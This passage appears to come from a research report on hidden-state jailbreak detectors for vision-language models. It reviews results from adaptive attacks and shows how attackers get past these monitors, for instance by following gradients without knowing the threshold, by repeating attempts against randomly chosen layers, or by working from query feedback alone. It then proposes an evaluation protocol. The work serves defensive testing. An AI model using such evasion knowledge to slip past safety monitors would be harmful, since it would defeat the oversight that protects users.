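| Model | Success of attacks that ignored the monitors | Success of attacks adapted to the learned monitor | Adapted attacks it flagged | Plain harmful prompts it flagged |
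|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is weak evidence of robustness. Each test used 15 prompts, so the drop from 13% to 7% is from two successes to one. The learned monitor flagged none of the attacks and missed many undisguised harmful prompts. The adapted attacks failed because the models didn't comply, and they rarely complied with the other attacks in this test either.

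The results give some support for combining monitors. Attacks adapted to the learned monitor triggered the simplest monitor 13% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But almost all of those attacks had failed anyway, and Mosafer doesn't report an attack designed to evade both monitors at once.

Retraining the protected model didn't help. Mosafer trained SmolLM2-135M over three rounds to produce a higher reading on known attacks, generating new attacks between rounds. When Mosafer attacked the final model, 53% of the attacks designed to evade the monitor succeeded, compared with 27% before the training, and none raised an alarm. With 15 prompts the increase could be chance, but there is no sign of protection. Three other training strengths gave success rates of 27% to 33%, also without alarms. The training may have failed partly because harmless prompts also scored higher afterwards,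 so the threshold had to rise from 1.27 to 4.78 to keep the same false positive rate.

Ordinary safety training can make a detector worse. Training a half-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 5% to 96%, but the detector's AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.541, close to chance. This was a single run, and the size of such changes depends on the word list. Still, a defender who retrains the protected model should test the detector again, even if the model's answers have become safer.

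Nobody appears to have published an adversarially trained hidden-state detector for vision-language models. Liang and colleagues trained theirs without attacks, while Hua and colleagues and Gan and colleagues used existing attacks. The closest work is probably by Malik, who adversarially trained image encoders but not a detector. Adversarially training a detector would take a lot of computation, because each new image has to evade the detector and still get a harmful answer from the model. Otherwise, the detector would learn to flag images that pose no danger.

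Mosafer's results may not carry over to images. An attack that adjusted the model's input vectors continuously, which is closer to attacking through an image, kept the monitor's reading low but never got the model to comply. This is some evidence against the idea that continuous inputs always make evasion easier. But the attack was only one method tested on two small models, and gradient-optimised images often jailbreak LLaVA.

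### Random layers and secret thresholds

A defender could choose at random which layer to read for each request. This assumes that the attacker can't find an image that evades detection at all the candidate layers. In LLaVA, random choice would only slightly reduce performance on non-adaptive attacks, since MCD's AUROC was 0.974 at layer 14, 0.980 at layer 15 and 0.986 at layer 16. But each layer only adds to the hidden state from the one before, so an image that weakens the signal at one of these layers may well weaken it at the others.

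Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If an image evades the detector at one of three layers, and the defender picks a layer at random for each request, the image passes a third of the time. After five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 87%. Checking all three layers every time would block this image and require little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues' static tests also support using more layers, since their probe let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, when it read every layer.

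Keeping the threshold secret helps even less if the attacker knows the rest of the detector. The threshold doesn't affect the gradient of the score, so the attacker can keep lowering the score without knowing the threshold. An attack that scores like a typical harmless request will pass at any practical threshold, because a threshold low enough to block it would also block about half of harmless requests.

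Hiding the detector's weights and the protected model as well is more useful, because the attacker can then learn only from which requests the service blocks. Still, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack succeeded against deployed text classifiers using only this information. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Limiting how many times an account can be blocked before it loses access would also help, since each failed attempt would bring the attacker closer to that limit.

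### Altering the image

A service can compress, blur, rotate or add noise to an image before the model reads it. This assumes that the attack depends on fine details that the alteration destroys. Random noise may not be enough, because random pixel changes move a detector's score much less than chosen changes of the same size. To a first approximation, adding noise to a finished attack would leave its low score almost unchanged. If the attack uses text drawn in the image, an alteration strong enough to make that text unreadable would also ruin ordinary photographs of signs and documents.

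JailGuard, one of the baselines in Hua and colleagues' main test, uses alterations to detect attacks. It makes several altered versions of the input, compares the model's answers, and flags the input if they differ too much. The results were:

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.440 | 64.1% | 51.9% |

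Hua and colleagues examined why JailGuard performed poorly on Qwen2.5-VL. The model consistently refused some attacks, so its answers hardly varied and JailGuard didn't flag them. These misses were harmless because the model had refused. Other attacks worked on every altered version, and JailGuard missed those too. Rotation also changed the answers to many harmless questions about photographs, which caused false alarms.

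These attacks were static, and some already survived the alterations. An attacker who knows which alterations a service uses can search for an image that works under most of them. Choosing the alterations at random makes this search harder, but the service can use only those that leave ordinary images readable, which limits how much an attack has to withstand.

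## What remains untested and how to test it

A static test measures how often a detector fails on attacks already collected, but an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test of a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who knows where to look may find one quickly.

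### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that ten detectors of altered images failed once the attacker took them into account. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues therefore tell designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as possible to break it themselves.

Designers mostly accepted the first part of this advice. The share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all 13 defences they examined. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a later image defence also had very little robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues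 (2025) got past 12 language-model defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they selected and published every result, so selective reporting doesn't explain the 13 out of 13. Because those defences protected image classifiers, their failure is only weak evidence about any particular hidden-state detector, but it is much stronger evidence about how designers test. Almost all of the 13 had already survived an adaptive attack, and a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Evaluators who report that an attack failed therefore also have to show that it was strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness.

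### The missing experiment

HiddenDetect has been tested against an adaptive attack, but only with text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduces the MTK detector, describes an attack designed to evade HiddenDetect and concludes that monitoring only selected layers lets an attacker hide harmful behaviour in the rest of the network. There is still no test that uses images and compares several kinds of detector under the same conditions.

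The choice of protected model matters more than it might seem. Wei and colleagues ran three collections of harmful requests with matching images on several undefended models, with these success rates:

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.1% | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.4% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

On Qwen3-VL, nearly all of these attacks fail without any detector, so their joint success rate would be at most 7% even against a useless one. But Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, used a different kind of image attack on the same 8-billion-parameter version and got harmful answers 57.7% of the time. A good set of test models would include LLaVA-1.6 (for comparison with earlier results), Qwen3-VL, and at least one much larger open-weight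 model.

Each model would run in five set-ups: with no detector, with HiddenDetect, with JDJN, with a text-only guard that checks the answer, and with both JDJN and the guard. JDJN is a good choice of learned detector because the argument that evading a detector conflicts with getting a harmful answer is strongest for JDJN. The text-only guard provides a contrast because it never sees the image.

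All the detectors should be compared at the same false positive rate, say 1%, because otherwise the comparison may only reflect which detector had the more aggressive threshold. For example, Zhang and colleagues' detector, a classifier built on CLIP, missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones at its default threshold. With a slightly lower threshold, it missed none but wrongly flagged 9.1%. For the combination, the 1% has to cover both parts, so each part needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone.

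The harmless data should include photographs, documents, screenshots, medical scans, plain text, and innocent questions about crime and security. The images should be varied because, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), the parts of a hidden state that reflect the type of input may align with the refusal direction even when the input is safe. Evaluators should also set the thresholds on one half of the data and measure the false positive rate on the other half. A precise estimate requires a lot of data. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

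The attackers would have one of three levels of access: white-box access to everything, the protected model's weights without the detector's details, or queries alone. White-box access is the most important. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from queries. A new random choice for each request meets that standard. The private examples used to train a detector probably don't, because replacing them means collecting new ones and retraining.

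Every set-up should face the same number of attempts per request. Evaluators should also report computing time, but equalising it would favour the guard, because each attempt against the guard requires a full answer. The attack budget should be generous, since Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

Even with equal budgets, each set-up needs an attack designed for it, preferably by people who want it to fail. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Human testers should also take part. In the cases where Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with an automated search, the humans collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

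### Counting successes

The main measure is the joint success rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on 8 of 100 requests and another on 6, with 3 requests in common. The average success rate is 7%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 11%. Comparing detectors by their averages can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Liang and colleagues found that detectors using a model's internal signals generally had a higher average AUROC than those that didn't, but not always a higher AUROC against the worst attack.

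Rerunning each finished image with the detector off would show whether an attack failed because the detector caught it or because the model refused. If images that pass HiddenDetect usually get refusals, while equally strong images made without regard to it get harmful answers, then evading the detector conflicts with getting a harmful answer. The joint success rate alone can't show this conflict.

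The choice of judge could change the outcome. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, had two automatic judges grade attacks on six vision-language models. The average success rates for two of the attacks were:

| Attack | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep (drawn text) | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| ImgJP (gradient-optimised image) | 46.1% | 42.1% |

FigStep is the stronger attack when GPT-4 is the judge, but ImgJP is much stronger under the other judge. The ranking of detectors could also reverse with the choice of judge, because some detectors are better against text drawn in an image and others against optimised pixels.

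An answer should count as harmful only if it gives usable help with the specific request, not just because it starts by agreeing. Automatic graders can do the first pass, but people should check all apparent attack successes and a sample of the failures, without knowing which detector was in use. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand because automatic graders are models that an attack can also fool.

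### Checking that the attack was strong enough

Carlini and colleagues describe several signs of a weak attack. One is a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget. The query-only attack of Zhang and colleagues passes this check. It targeted the CLIP detector in their defence, which refuses the riskiest inputs and adds harmless examples to the prompt for the uncertain ones. As they allowed larger changes to the input, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose:

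| Largest change allowed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.6% | 32.2% | 38.2% | 43.7% | 46.8% | 57.7% |

The steady rise in the success rate suggests that the attack worked as intended. But the rate was still rising at the largest change tested, so 46.8% is not the most an attacker could achieve. Training the detector to be more robust reduced the success rate to 40.8%. The number of search steps needs a similar check. If doubling it produces more successes, the original search stopped too early.

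The attack should also beat the undefended model, because an attack that can't jailbreak the model alone says nothing about the detector. Wei and colleagues' white-box test is the closest existing image test of a hidden-state defence, and it passes this check. Their defence removes the jailbreak shift instead of blocking requests. On 100 requests to LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| Attack | Success |
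|---|---|
| Ignores the defence, which is off | 79% |
| Ignores the defence, which is on | 12% |
| Designed to evade the defence, three versions | 14%, 6% and 12% |

Full knowledge of the defence barely helped the attacker, which is encouraging for the defender. However, the attacker had to find one image patch that worked for all 100 requests, which is harder than making a new image for each. One adaptive attack also did worse than the attack that ignored the defence, so trying to evade the defence may have made the search less effective. A better test would give the attacker a larger budget and allow a separate image for each request.

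Tests should also confirm that an attack with no limits succeeds. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) shows why. In one test, an attacker with gradient access tried to push the detector's scores for 20 text prompts below zero. The average fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt passed. The paper explains that the allowed change was far too small for the distance the scores had to move. The result therefore measures the limit on the attacker more than the detector's robustness.

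An attack on an image classifier always works if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An attack on a jailbreak detector has no such guarantee, because the harmful request stays the same and there may be no image that both passes the detector and gets the model to answer. Evaluators can still test these two goals separately. With no limit on the image, the attack should be able to pass the detector when the model's answer doesn't matter, and to get the model to answer when the detector is off.

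Researchers can also test the attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the detector, for which they know a successful image exists. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of check for new attacks. If the attack can't find the planted weakness, its failure against the real detector is weak evidence that the detector is robust. Finally, white-box attacks should do at least as well as query-only ones. If they don't, the gradients are probably misleading the search.

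### How many requests the test needs

Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so most tests are small. Derya and Sunar's 7% came from 7 successes in 100 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. Wei and colleagues' 14 successes with adaptation give an interval of about 8% to 22%, and the 12 successes without it give about 6% to 20%, so the difference between the two could easily be chance.

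Even a perfect result leaves some room for failure. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack never succeeds in n attempts, the highest success rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This rate is about 3% after 100 attempts and about 14% after 20, the number in the test that barely moved the scores. Evaluators need about 300 attempts without a success to lower it to 1%.

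Comparing two detectors takes more requests than testing one. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one, evaluators need about 435 requests per detector if each detector gets different requests. Using the same requests for both is usually more efficient. Azov and colleagues compare detectors with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the two detectors had different outcomes. Suppose attackers beat detector A on 25 of 200 requests and detector B on 15, including 10 on which they beat both. They then beat only A on 15 requests and only B on 5. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, which is the chance of getting at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails in 20 coin tosses. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give about 10%, which is weaker evidence that the detectors differ.

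These calculations cover only the uncertainty from the random choice of requests, not the usually larger uncertainty about whether someone will invent a better attack. Near-copies of a request also provide less information than the same number of distinct requests.

### What the results would mean

The table gives the results that would matter most, assuming that the attack passed the checks above:

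| Set-up | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Images that pass it usually get refusals | The joint success rate is close to the success rate with no detector |
| JDJN | The joint success rate stays low as a white-box attacker's budget grows | Images that give its neurons harmless-looking values still get harmful answers |
| Guard on the answer | It catches usable harmful answers even when the attacker knows its weights | The model writes usable harmful answers that the guard rates as safe |
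| JDJN and the guard | Far fewer attacks succeed than against the better of the two alone | Attacks succeed about as often as against the better of the two alone |

Testing at all three levels of access would help explain why a detector does well. If HiddenDetect stops attackers who don't know its details but not those with white-box access, its protection depends mostly on secrecy and may not last. If JDJN stops both, that would be much better evidence that a successful image attack has to leave traces.

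The attack success rate without the detector matters too. Reducing it from 80% to 8% is much stronger evidence that a detector works than reducing it from 8% to 5%, even though the second result has the lower final rate.

### Conditions without evidence

A good result in this experiment would still apply only to the conditions tested. For hidden-state detectors facing adaptive image attacks, there appears to be little or no evidence on the following:

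- Recent and larger models. Wei and colleagues ran their adaptive test only on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and no model in their other tests had more than 19 billion parameters. Azov and colleagues' main models have about 2 to 4 billion. Outside researchers can't test hidden-state detectors on the leading closed models, because they don't have access to the hidden states.
- Several images or video. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) plots the hidden states of models given video, but doing so doesn't test a detector. Every extra image or frame gives the attacker more of the input to control, while HiddenDetect still reads a single token position.
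- Long conversations. *LLaVAShield* (2025) presents an external guard for conversations with images, but there seems to be no hidden-state counterpart tested against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks spread over several turns generally succeeded more often as harmful material accumulated, including on GPT-5.4, so a test with one question and one image may understate the risk.
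- Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The guard in *GuardTrace-VL* reads this reasoning, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes adjusting hidden states early in the reasoning to make the model safer. Neither is a hidden-state detector. A detector that finishes before the reasoning starts could miss a harmful plan that the model forms later.
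- Attackers who can only send queries. None of the studies discussed so far tests such an attacker with images against a hidden-state detector. Zhang and colleagues' attack targeted a separate CLIP classifier, and Anthropic's reward programme for its probe didn't mention images.
- Images that survive resizing. None of these studies reports whether an image that evades a hidden-state detector still does so after a service resizes or compresses it. Wei and colleagues altered images at exactly the size the model reads. If resizing usually spoils the attack, white-box results overstate the danger to real services, unless attackers can design images that allow for it.
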